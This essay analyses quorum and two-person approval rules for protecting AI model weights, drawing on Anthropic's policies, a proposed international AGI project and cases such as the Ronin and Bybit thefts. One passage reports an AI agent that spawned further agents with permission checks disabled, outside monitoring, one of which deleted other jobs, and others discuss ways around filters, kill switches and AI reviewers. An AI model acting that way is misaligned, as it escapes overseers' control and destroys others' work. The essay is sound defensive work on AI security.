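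In October 2024 Anthropic published a more specific plan, which added mandatory reviews of changes to the software that runs its models. An engineer who can change the program that loads the weights could otherwise make it copy them. The plan also included decoys, such as fake weights files, that alert the security team when an intruder opens them.

Anthropic already had a two-person rule for access to model weights when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic says an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Cloud companies that host Claude must have equivalent protections, including approval controls for deploying a model.

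The description requires only a "second party", which could be a colleague on the same team. Anthropic also listed "reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls among its next steps, so at least some controls had exceptions at the time.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

The two-party rule is part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic's protections for models that might help people with basic scientific training make weapons such as biological ones. Among insiders, ASL-3 is meant to stop "basic" ones, who cannot get into the systems that process weights, but not "sophisticated" ones, who have permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access.

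Anyone entitled to ask for access under the two-party rule is therefore a "sophisticated" insider by definition, whatever their skill. The rule still makes theft harder for these people, but Anthropic does not promise that its security would stop them.

Until 14 May 2025 the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains why the company widened the exclusion. Anthropic was concerned about large numbers of people getting an unrestricted model, which it thought more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards) than through theft. It therefore judged that the few employees who could steal the weights added little to the risk.

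That argument works for a thief who keeps the weights, but not for one who publishes them, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

A critic outside Anthropic argued that the company was promising more than it could deliver. ASL-3 is supposed to stop corporate espionage, but Claude runs in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose executives could in principle order staff to take the weights from the machines. Anthropic staff replied that the same protections applied in its partners' data centres. They also counted people with authorised access at those partners as insiders, which put theft backed by a partner's executives outside the standard, and they considered such a theft unlikely anyway.

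Much of the disagreement was about the phrase "access to systems that process model weights". The phrase could mean only people with permission to use the weights, or anyone who can walk up to the machine, which the critic thought might be 2,000 to 3,000 people. One Anthropic employee had read it the first way and could not explain the wording.

Anthropic has kept the rule since then. According to its February 2026 risk report, a second employee must approve access to weights and "other sensitive resources". Anthropic still excluded sophisticated insiders, but now said that stopping them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In 2025 it had argued that its models did not yet need such protection.

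Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists the two-party rule again, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the 186-page document by the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the ten listed security measures from the public version without identifying the six. In February it had withheld a note attached to the two-party rule itself. Anthropic has good reasons not to publish its weaknesses, but outsiders therefore cannot tell how many ways around the rule exist.

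In the 2023 proposal, nobody had permanent access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in April and reduced the number of "human and automated accounts with standing access" to systems containing weights or customer data, but it does not report eliminating them. These accounts can be used without a request, so no second person gets the chance to refuse.

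### Running the official model without its safeguards

A rule about opening the weights does not control how the model runs. ai.rud.is describes two incidents from the August report that illustrate the difference.

From May 2025 to April 2026, the outside firms that Anthropic pays to give feedback on Claude's answers used Claude without the filters that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged roughly 133 million messages and answers with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

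The official model was running without one of its constraints, but nobody had copied any weights, so the two-party rule did not apply. To cover this case, a company would need a separate rule requiring a second approval to turn off a filter. Even then, the approver would have had to realise that the setting also stopped the logging.

In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them. Staff found out when one deleted many other jobs. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

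The report does not connect this incident with access to weights, but the incident points to a possible problem with any approval rule. If a second person approves an employee's access, the employee's agents may be able to use it too. The approver would then be agreeing to actions by programs that do not exist yet, unless the system requires a new approval for each one.

### How far companies are from stopping the strongest attackers

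RAND, an American research institute, defines five security levels for model weights, based on the attackers each level should withstand. Level 4 is meant to withstand most routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and level 5 the operations those states care about most.

In its current policy, Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 security for the whole industry once models can either replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Once models reach the AI research threshold, it also recommends that a company be able to stop its own chief executive and its most privileged engineers from getting around its rules on using the models.

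That last recommendation comes close to calling for a quorum, because a control that the chief executive can switch off alone would not meet it. But the policy leaves the method open and mentions monitoring, separating access and other controls. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations if its competitors do not.

According to ai.rud.is's summary of Anthropic's August report, no leading developer, Anthropic included, can currently stop sophisticated insiders and the best state hackers. Anthropic has a commercial reason to say that its competitors are no better, but no obvious reason to understate its own security.

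Anthropic is testing stronger measures. It reported in the October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had built prototype environments cut off from outside networks to find out how much they would slow its work. It had not focused on the physical security such environments would need. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

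Anthropic also built a prototype that checks whether answers in its live service come from a specific set of weights. The check is related to the recomputation method of Rinberg and colleagues, now tried on real traffic. As part of this work, Anthropic started to cryptographically sign all of its internal token traffic, which has so far revealed one harmless fault. Checking the weights this way could expose an altered model inside the official service, but not a second instance whose answers never pass through the check.

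Many other companies have safety policies, but a company can follow such a policy and still let one engineer access model weights without a second approval. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The policies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and commit the companies to testing whether their models are approaching them.

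### Who approves a release

Approving access to the weights and approving the release of a model are separate decisions, and at Anthropic different people make them. Every three to six months, the company's experts write a report on the risks of its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety policy, decide whether the report's assessment is adequate and what it means for releasing or developing models. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

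| Decision at Anthropic | Who has to agree | Others involved |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the weights | The employee and a second person | None named |
| Accepting a risk report and the release plans that depend on it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust are informed |
| The same, if the case relies heavily on risks that other companies' models already create | Chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board and Trust | Outside reviewers in some cases |
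| Changing the safety policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose, board approves | Trust is consulted |

The third row, the strictest, applies when Anthropic admits that AI is creating a high risk across the industry but argues that its own models add relatively little. The Trust can also demand an outside review and must approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot block a release.

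These approvals cover a risk assessment and the plans based on it, not individual copies. Once the company has decided to release a model, its engineers can start as many instances as customers need without going back to the chief executive, and the policy does not limit the number of copies. An employee with approved access to the weights could also internally run a model that nobody has approved for release, although the risk reports are supposed to cover the riskiest internal models.

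### What California's law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic says its own framework also covers protecting weights and responding to safety incidents. According to a summary Anthropic published when it endorsed the bill, developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. They must give the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

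The law does not require a second person to approve access to weights, or an outside body to approve a release. But developers face fines if they break the commitments in their frameworks, so a company that writes two-party approval into its framework could be fined for ignoring it. The company could presumably remove that risk by rewriting the framework.

The duty to disclose assessments of internal models is also relevant to hidden instances, since it gives the state some information about models the public never sees. But disclosure depends on the developer knowing what is running, and an employee who starts an unapproved instance is unlikely to write a risk assessment for it.

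In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed an outline for a law that would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. Deliberate, malicious changes to the weights would also count if they were unauthorised. Theft of the weights would therefore be an incident even if nobody had yet used them to cause harm. The definition would not make theft harder, and developers could only report thefts they had noticed.

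### A quorum of countries

The most detailed proposal for an international quorum is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should prepare for very advanced AI. The paper proposes that a group of mostly democratic countries build artificial general intelligence together and ban the largest training runs outside the project. The proposal is based on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites jointly.

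The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part. Decryption would require a quorum of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, so any four could prevent it. The purpose is to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has succeeded.

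Votes would be divided less equally than shares of the weights. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, including whether to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need at least five other founders to agree, and the others could make no major decision without it. Each founder would count equally for decryption, so six founders could decrypt the weights without American consent, even though they would lack the votes to deploy the model.

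Forethought adds a draft treaty, which is weaker than the proposal it is meant to put into practice. It does not mention the encrypted weights, and it requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions, without the separate agreement of the founders. This could matter a great deal. Up to 23 percent of the shares are for sale to other countries and to companies, but companies get no votes. If companies bought all 23 percent and the project counted only the countries' shares, the United States would have

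52 / 77 = 67.5 percent

of the votes. That is just over two thirds, so it could make every major decision alone. This is probably an oversight, since Forethought presents the note as unfinished work and expects many of its details to be wrong. It does show how easily a quorum can disappear between a proposal and a legal text.

### After one country has decrypted the weights

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. Six founders would have to approve decryption before the model could run there on ordinary machines. If the American government then seized the building, its engineers could copy the decrypted weights from the machines' memory without asking the other founders again.

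Training makes the problem worse because it constantly produces new weights, which start out readable inside the data centre where the run takes place. The founders' parts of last month's encrypted model don't protect this month's better one. The project would have to encrypt every new version before anyone at the site could copy it, and the host would physically control the machines that did this.

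Forethought's main safeguard at this stage is a set of kill switches in the data centres that the leaders of all founding members could access. The draft treaty leaves these out too. The host can easily defeat a switch that relies on a "stop" signal by cutting the cable first. A lease would be safer. The machines would stop unless they received a new permission signed by six founders, say every hour, so cutting the cable would shut the model down.

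But someone who controls the building could alter the machines so they no longer check for permission. Proposals from 2025 for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" aim to prevent this by placing a second processor beside each AI chip to enforce agreed rules, with a protective casing to guard both against tampering. If changing the rules required signatures from several countries, the host could not change them simply by installing new software.

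The casing would have to withstand a government with its own laboratories and as much time as it wanted. Researchers have already broken into today's secure enclaves with cheap equipment, although a casing built for this purpose should be harder to open. Chip controls also don't affect weights that the host has already moved to chips without them. The founders include countries that make essential chip-making equipment and parts, so they could insist on controls in new chips, but they could do little about chips already installed.

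Otherwise, the host would keep to the agreement mostly for fear of retaliation. Forethought lists threats that other countries could use to bring the United States into the project, such as withholding chips and chip-making machines, closing their markets to American AI and banning their citizens from working on it. They could carry out the same threats to punish a country that broke the agreement. Most of these measures would take months or years to hurt, however, and a government that had just gained sole control of a far more capable AI might decide it could withstand the harm.

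A quorum could keep control after the start only if no country ever had the whole model. The founders could divide the model's layers among their machines, but this would make it much slower. The host could also try to retrain the missing layers, and a government with half of the project's computers on its territory would probably have enough computing power to do so.

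## Would a quorum lower the risk, and what stands in its way?

A quorum could make it much harder to steal a closed model's weights if the keyholders are independent of one another and understand what they approve. Quorums in other fields have often failed on one of these points. No quorum would prevent copying of models whose weights anyone can download.

### The arithmetic

Suppose five people each hold a share of the key to a model's weights, and a thief has a probability p = 0.1 of getting any one share, by hacking, bribery or threats. If success with one holder makes success with the others no more likely, the formula for accidental matches between models also gives the chance P of a theft. For a 3-of-5 quorum it adds the chances of getting exactly three, four and five shares:

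10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009,

compared with 0.1 for a single keyholder. The comparison is even more favourable if the alternative is five employees who can each open the weights alone. A thief would then need only one of them, and the chance would be 41 percent.

Now suppose that a single cause, such as a flaw in software they all use, has a probability c of exposing every holder at once. The total risk becomes

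c + (1 − c)P.

With c = 0.02, the risk for the 3-of-5 quorum rises to about 0.028. The table also shows how often the holders themselves could not open the weights if each holder is unavailable 10 percent of the time.

| Shares needed | Theft, independent holders | Theft, with a 2% common cause | Owner locked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 41% | 42% | 0.001% |
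| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 10% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.0% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% | 41% |

If the holders are independent, requiring all five shares makes theft almost impossible, but the owner is locked out 41 percent of the time. With the common cause, requiring five shares instead of three lowers the risk of theft only from 2.8 to 2 percent. An owner who already has a 3-of-5 quorum would therefore do better to separate the holders than to require more shares.

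These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for model weights. The formula also counts any three stolen shares as a theft, even if three rival thieves hold one each and never combine them. The assumption of independence matters more, and it can fail in several ways, as real quorums show.

### Ronin: one company with five signatures

In March 2022 hackers robbed Ronin, a blockchain network built for the online game Axie Infinity. Withdrawals of users' deposits needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that confirmed transactions. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the company Sky Mavis controlled four of the nine. The hackers compromised a Sky Mavis employee and used that person's access to reach all four.

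The attackers got the fifth signature through an old permission. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users, an organisation called Axie DAO had allowed the company to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. The stolen cryptocurrency was worth about $540 million at the time, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025).

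If the nine validators had been independent, each with a 10 percent risk, the chance of losing five would have been about 1 in 1,100. The chance was closer to 1 in 10 because a thief inside Sky Mavis could obtain five signatures.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five because some validators kept falling behind the network. After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight and blamed the small number of validators. But extra validators help only if different organisations run them.

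The keyholders for a model could have the same problem if five executives all use one login service, or if five companies keep their shares with the same cloud provider. An owner should count how many separate break-ins a thief would need, and repeat the count whenever one holder lets another act for it.

Theft of weights would be harder to notice than theft of money. Sky Mavis took six days to discover the theft from Ronin, and did so only because a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. Copying a model takes nothing away from its owner, so no customer would complain. Theft of weights would also be harder to remedy, because a developer cannot make them secret again, whereas Sky Mavis could promise to reimburse its users.

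### Threats against keyholders

Criminals can also force honest keyholders to cooperate. Pedersen (2017) describes two British examples in *Two-Person Control*, a history of the method from the American weapons laboratory Sandia. In 2004 a gang held hostage the families of two Northern Bank officials in Belfast, and forced the officials, who both had keys to the vault, to help steal £26.5 million. In 1983 robbers at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow poured flammable liquid over the two guards who had the keys and combinations. An employee working with the robbers had told them which guards to threaten.

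In both cases the holders worked at the same place, so one gang could reach them together. Holders in different countries would be harder to coerce at the same time, and under a 3-of-5 rule the gang would have to find three of them. Keeping their names secret would also help, but then outsiders could not check that the holders are independent.

Organisations tend to underestimate cooperation between insiders. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a survey of nuclear security experts in which most considered a lone insider a highly credible threat, but none gave a group of insiders that rating. Yet conspiracies of insiders made up about 10 percent of the cases in one database of crimes. This figure cannot go into the formula because it is a share of crimes, not a yearly probability, but it is a reason not to set the common cause at zero.

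### Bybit: three signatures on a false request

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025 even though nobody stole its signers' keys. Transfers out of its main reserve required three approvals. The chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives approved what looked like a routine transfer, and the money was gone half an hour later.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct how the attack worked. Bybit managed its approvals through a website run by another company, Safe. The hackers got into the computer of a Safe developer and added code to the site that acted only on Bybit's transactions:

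1. A signer opened the expected transfer and chose to approve it.
2. The code replaced the transfer with a different request just before the signer's device signed it.
3. The code then put the original details back, so the next signer also saw an ordinary transfer.
4. Once the hackers had three signatures on the hidden request, they submitted it. It replaced the program that controlled the reserve with one of their own.

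The signers' devices may have displayed the altered request, but as technical data that was hard to tell from a genuine request. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers trusted the website and approved without checking carefully. The three approvals therefore gave little more protection than one, because all three people relied on the same website.

People approving a model launch would face the same difficulty. A request identifies the weights and software by their hashes, and nobody can tell by looking at a hash whether it belongs to software with the official filter or to a version with the filter removed. Each approver would need a separate device that computes the hashes from the files and explains the request in plain words, including details such as which model will run, where and for how long. Ideally, different suppliers would write the software for these devices.

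Rivas and colleagues also recommend a simpler wallet that can only make transfers, and an automatic check of each transaction against fixed rules. The equivalent for weights would be a system that can start a model in an approved enclave but has no command for exporting it. Bybit's money could leave as soon as the signatures were valid, but a developer has the advantage of being able to delay access after approval while someone else checks the request.

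### The cryptographers who lost a key

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not read the results of its election because one of its three trustees, Moti Yung, had lost his share of the decryption key. The association had required all three shares so that no two trustees could secretly decrypt the votes. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the association decided to hold the vote again, this time requiring only two of the three shares.

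A reader commenting on Schneier's article pointed out that the new rule allows the collusion the old one was meant to prevent. With the same 10 percent probabilities as before, the change reduces the chance of a lockout from 27 to 2.8 percent and raises the chance of abuse from 0.1 to 2.8 percent. Another reader suggested five trustees and a threshold of three, which would bring both chances below 1 percent.

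The association lost some time and had to apologise. A developer that lost the only key to its best model might lose a training run worth billions of dollars, so it would almost certainly keep a backup. The backup needs its own quorum, because if one administrator can open it alone, a thief can ignore the original quorum and target that administrator.

### A quorum that meets four times a year

The internet's domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, has such a backup. Special hardware in two secure facilities protects a root key, which lets computers check that the system's top-level records are genuine. Each facility has seven officers with smartcards, and three of them must take part for the hardware to work. According to APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021), seven other people hold parts of the key that encrypts the backup, for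 use only after a disaster.

The officers are volunteers from outside the organisations that run the system. Anyone with enough technical knowledge can apply. Their smartcards stay in safe deposit boxes that need two keys, one held by the officer and the other by IANA, the body that manages the root key. So neither the volunteers nor IANA's staff can use the root key alone.

IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* lists at least 13 people who must attend each ceremony, including an outside auditor and a witness who records every departure from the script. IANA tries to have a fourth officer present in case one of the three cannot take part. Small departures from the script are apparently common. An officer writing for LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, reported that the 57th ceremony was the first in two years without any.

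The ceremonies usually take place only four times a year. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* explains that each one typically uses the root key to sign a set of working keys, which are then used for everyday signing over the next three months. A developer could adopt a similar system. Every three months, a quorum would approve a model, its filters and a maximum number of instances, and software would handle individual launches.

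However, the root key never has to leave its hardware and only signs a few short files. A model's weights are loaded on many processors and are in use all day, which gives a thief far more opportunities. The ceremonies are good evidence that volunteers, staff and auditors can run a quorum reliably for years, but not that a quorum could protect something in constant use.

### Two people and a nuclear weapon

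The American air force does not allow anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. Pedersen lists the conditions that both people present must meet, including passing a reliability check, knowing the task and being able to recognise quickly when the other does something wrong. An earlier navy document required two people but did not mention this last ability.

A company that lets any colleague approve access to weights may not meet that standard. The second person would need to understand what the command does and have time to read the code. A harmful line in a long program is much harder to notice than a technician opening the wrong panel.

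The armed forces can impose conditions that most companies cannot, such as constant supervision, and people will usually notice if a warhead is missing. The two-person rule also offers little protection against a leader who can order both people to act. Two officers must turn their keys to launch a missile, but the American president can order the launch alone, and a chief executive may have the same power over two engineers who must both agree.

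An organisation can announce a two-person rule and still fail to implement it properly. The National Security Agency (NSA) introduced one for its data centres after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its secrets in 2013. In 2016 the Department of Defense's inspector general found that the agency had at least partially implemented the rule but had no guidance on managing keys. Two years later the agency's own inspector general found that it had still not implemented the rule properly, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). If an intelligence agency needed more than five years after a major leak, a company racing to release products could easily take as long.

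### Approvals without scrutiny

People who approve many harmless requests tend to stop reading them. The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which used to ask users for permission before most actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. Most of the requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness.

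Anthropic also tested whether people would stop dangerous commands. According to the software company Hyrax, they stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 percent. The rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

A quorum can make this worse. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a request goes through unless at least three holders refuse it. If each notices a dangerous request with probability 0.136, independently of the others, the chance that three refuse is only about 2 percent. A single approver would stop 13.6 percent. The result changes if one objection is enough to pause the request until somebody investigates:

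1 − (1 − 0.136)⁵ ≈ 0.52.

Any holder could then delay a launch, but the rule would catch about half of the dangerous requests instead of one in 50. Holders who see four requests a year would probably also read them more carefully than programmers who see dozens in an afternoon.

Adding reviewers also has limits. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that extra guards can make a nuclear plant less safe, partly because each guard relies on the others. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on how strong this effect is, which nobody has measured. Both start with one guard who is 75 percent effective. Each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points in Sagan's example, and multiplies it by 0.85 in Bunn's alternative. The table applies both assumptions to reviewers and shows the chance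 that at least one notices a bad request.

| Reviewers | Sagan's assumption | Bunn's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |

A second reviewer helps under both assumptions, while a fifth adds little or does serious harm. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), a later simulation of guards, supported two of Sagan's three reasons why more guards can mean less security. None of this work covered people who approve access to software, but it is a reason to give each keyholder something specific to check.

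### Thousands of legitimate copies

A large AI service constantly starts and replaces instances of its models. If it started 1,000 instances a day and each needed three five-minute approvals, approvers would spend 250 hours a day reviewing them. Nobody could do this carefully, and the reviews would delay service to customers.

Pre-approved templates are the usual answer. The quorum approves a signed list of conditions, for example that a specific model may run with specific filters on named machines, with at most 500 instances at once, until the end of March. Software checks each launch against the list, and only exceptions go back to the keyholders. Many programmers already work this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets software approve ordinary coding steps but personally reviews work that affects other teams.

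Templates also create a risk. The permission that undermined Ronin's quorum was a kind of pre-approval, granted for a good reason and then forgotten. Templates should therefore expire automatically, and changing one should require the full quorum.

The software that applies the template also becomes a target. A thief who controls it might start more instances or remove the limit on how many can run. If enclaves release the decryption key only to the approved model with its filters, those instances would at least keep their constraints.

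### Emergencies

A data centre can fail at night, and a developer may have to move its service within minutes. The quorum could approve spare machines in advance, so that staff only need to switch them on. Shutting down a dangerous instance should not require a quorum, because the instance would keep running until three people had approved. Letting one person shut it down would occasionally cause an unnecessary outage.

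Many companies also keep an emergency account that bypasses the normal approvals. If one person can use it alone, and a thief has a 10 percent chance of getting into it, the total risk with a 3-of-5 quorum rises from 0.9 to about 11 percent, which is worse than having a single keyholder. A lower threshold for emergencies, such as two approvals with a short time limit, would add less risk than letting one person bypass the quorum.

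Pressure from customers can weaken a quorum permanently. Sky Mavis chose a low threshold because some validators were slow, and it asked for Axie DAO's permission because it had too many users. These decisions kept the service running but also helped the hackers.

### Who chooses the keyholders

If the chief executive appoints all five holders and can dismiss them, the chief executive may control all five shares in practice. Outside holders solve that problem, but they may need legal protection, secure equipment and enough knowledge of the model to judge a request. They could also use their power to refuse as leverage, for example by demanding access to the model.

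The root key's volunteers come from a technical community that has an interest in a reliable internet. AI has no equivalent group that companies, governments and the public all trust. Drawing the holders from employees, outside experts and a public body would make them more independent, though probably slower to agree. The owner would also need rules for replacing a holder who dies, resigns or loses a share.

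### The cost of working this way

Strict security slows people down, and competitors may not accept the same delay. Anthropic reports that business customers who replaced manual approvals with automatic review completed about 25 percent more code changes. This suggests that frequent approvals slow work noticeably, although those customers may differ from the rest in other ways, and Anthropic wants people to use the feature.

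Staff may also refuse to work under such rules. Pedersen describes researchers who resisted two-person rules in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball warns that top engineers would rather join a start-up than move to an isolated site. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report on protecting weights, replies in the same article that most people at an AI company never need to read the full weights of the best model. If so, the strictest rules would affect only small groups.

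Nevo's reply is persuasive for copying the weights, which few people have to do, but less so for research that constantly alters them. Managers of that research may tell staff to get around the rule. Bunn and Sagan give many examples of organisations that bent security rules to meet deadlines or avoid inconvenience. At one Russian nuclear institute, staff switched off a radiation detector every Thursday because work next door kept setting it off, so any employee planning a theft would have known which day to choose.

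### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer is an obvious remedy for careless approvals because it does not get bored. In the test that Hyrax describes, Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, and did equally well late in a session. Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier, and the test used programming commands rather than requests for model weights, but the gap between the classifier and human reviewers is very large.

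Several AI reviewers would not necessarily be better than one. If three independent reviewers each missed 11 percent of the dangerous requests, only about 0.1 percent would get past all three. But three copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes, so the figure could stay close to 11 percent. A thief who finds wording that deceives one copy can use it on the others. Models from different companies would be more independent, though they often learn from similar data.

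The reviewer should also not be the model that the quorum protects, because that model could be approving its own release or copying. A human majority does not solve the problem if the humans read only an AI-written summary. Like Bybit's signers, they would be approving whatever the software showed them. It would be safer if AI systems could reject or flag requests but only people could approve them. A mistaken AI reviewer could then delay a copy but not authorise one.

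### Does a quorum concentrate power?

Whether a quorum concentrates power depends on what it replaces. It spreads power more widely than letting a chief executive copy or run the model alone, but less widely than publishing the weights. No keyholder can act alone, but together the keyholders control a model that nobody else has, and they could agree to use it for themselves.

A higher threshold makes abuse by the group less likely, but it gives each member more power to obstruct. When k of n holders must approve a request, n − k + 1 holders can block it. If three of five must approve, it also takes three to block. If all five must approve, any one of them can block every request, including one for a copy needed to repair a service.

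The holders' interests matter as much as their number. American lawmakers considered this when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a civilian commission control over nuclear research. As Pedersen explains, the armed forces could then no longer develop nuclear weapons on their own. Using the root key similarly requires both outside volunteers and IANA's staff. A quorum of five managers from one company doesn't divide control between groups with different interests in this way.

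The claim that quorums disperse power is therefore convincing when the keyholders come from institutions with different interests and the company cannot replace them at will. Even then, a quorum that only controls copying leaves the company free to decide how to use the model and who may buy access to it. Extending the quorum to those decisions would restrain the company further but also give the keyholders much more power over the public.

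### The four routes compared

Requiring a quorum both to access the weights and to start new instances would affect the four routes to an unconstrained copy very differently. The table assumes that the developer encrypts the weights and that its machines will not start a model without approval.

| Route | Effect of a quorum | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the safeguards from openly released weights | Leaves it untouched after release. Beforehand, a quorum could decide whether to publish the weights. | Anyone with the file can alter and run it without asking. |
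| Theft or leak of closed weights | Blocks a lone thief who needs the key, and slows one who can compromise several holders. | A thief copies the decrypted weights from memory, or a partner leaks a copy it received with approval. |
| Distillation | Leaves it untouched. | The copier needs only the model's answers. |
| Unapproved instance on the developer's own systems | Blocks it if no single person can switch off the check. | Approvers accept a misleading request, or someone misuses a template or an emergency account. |
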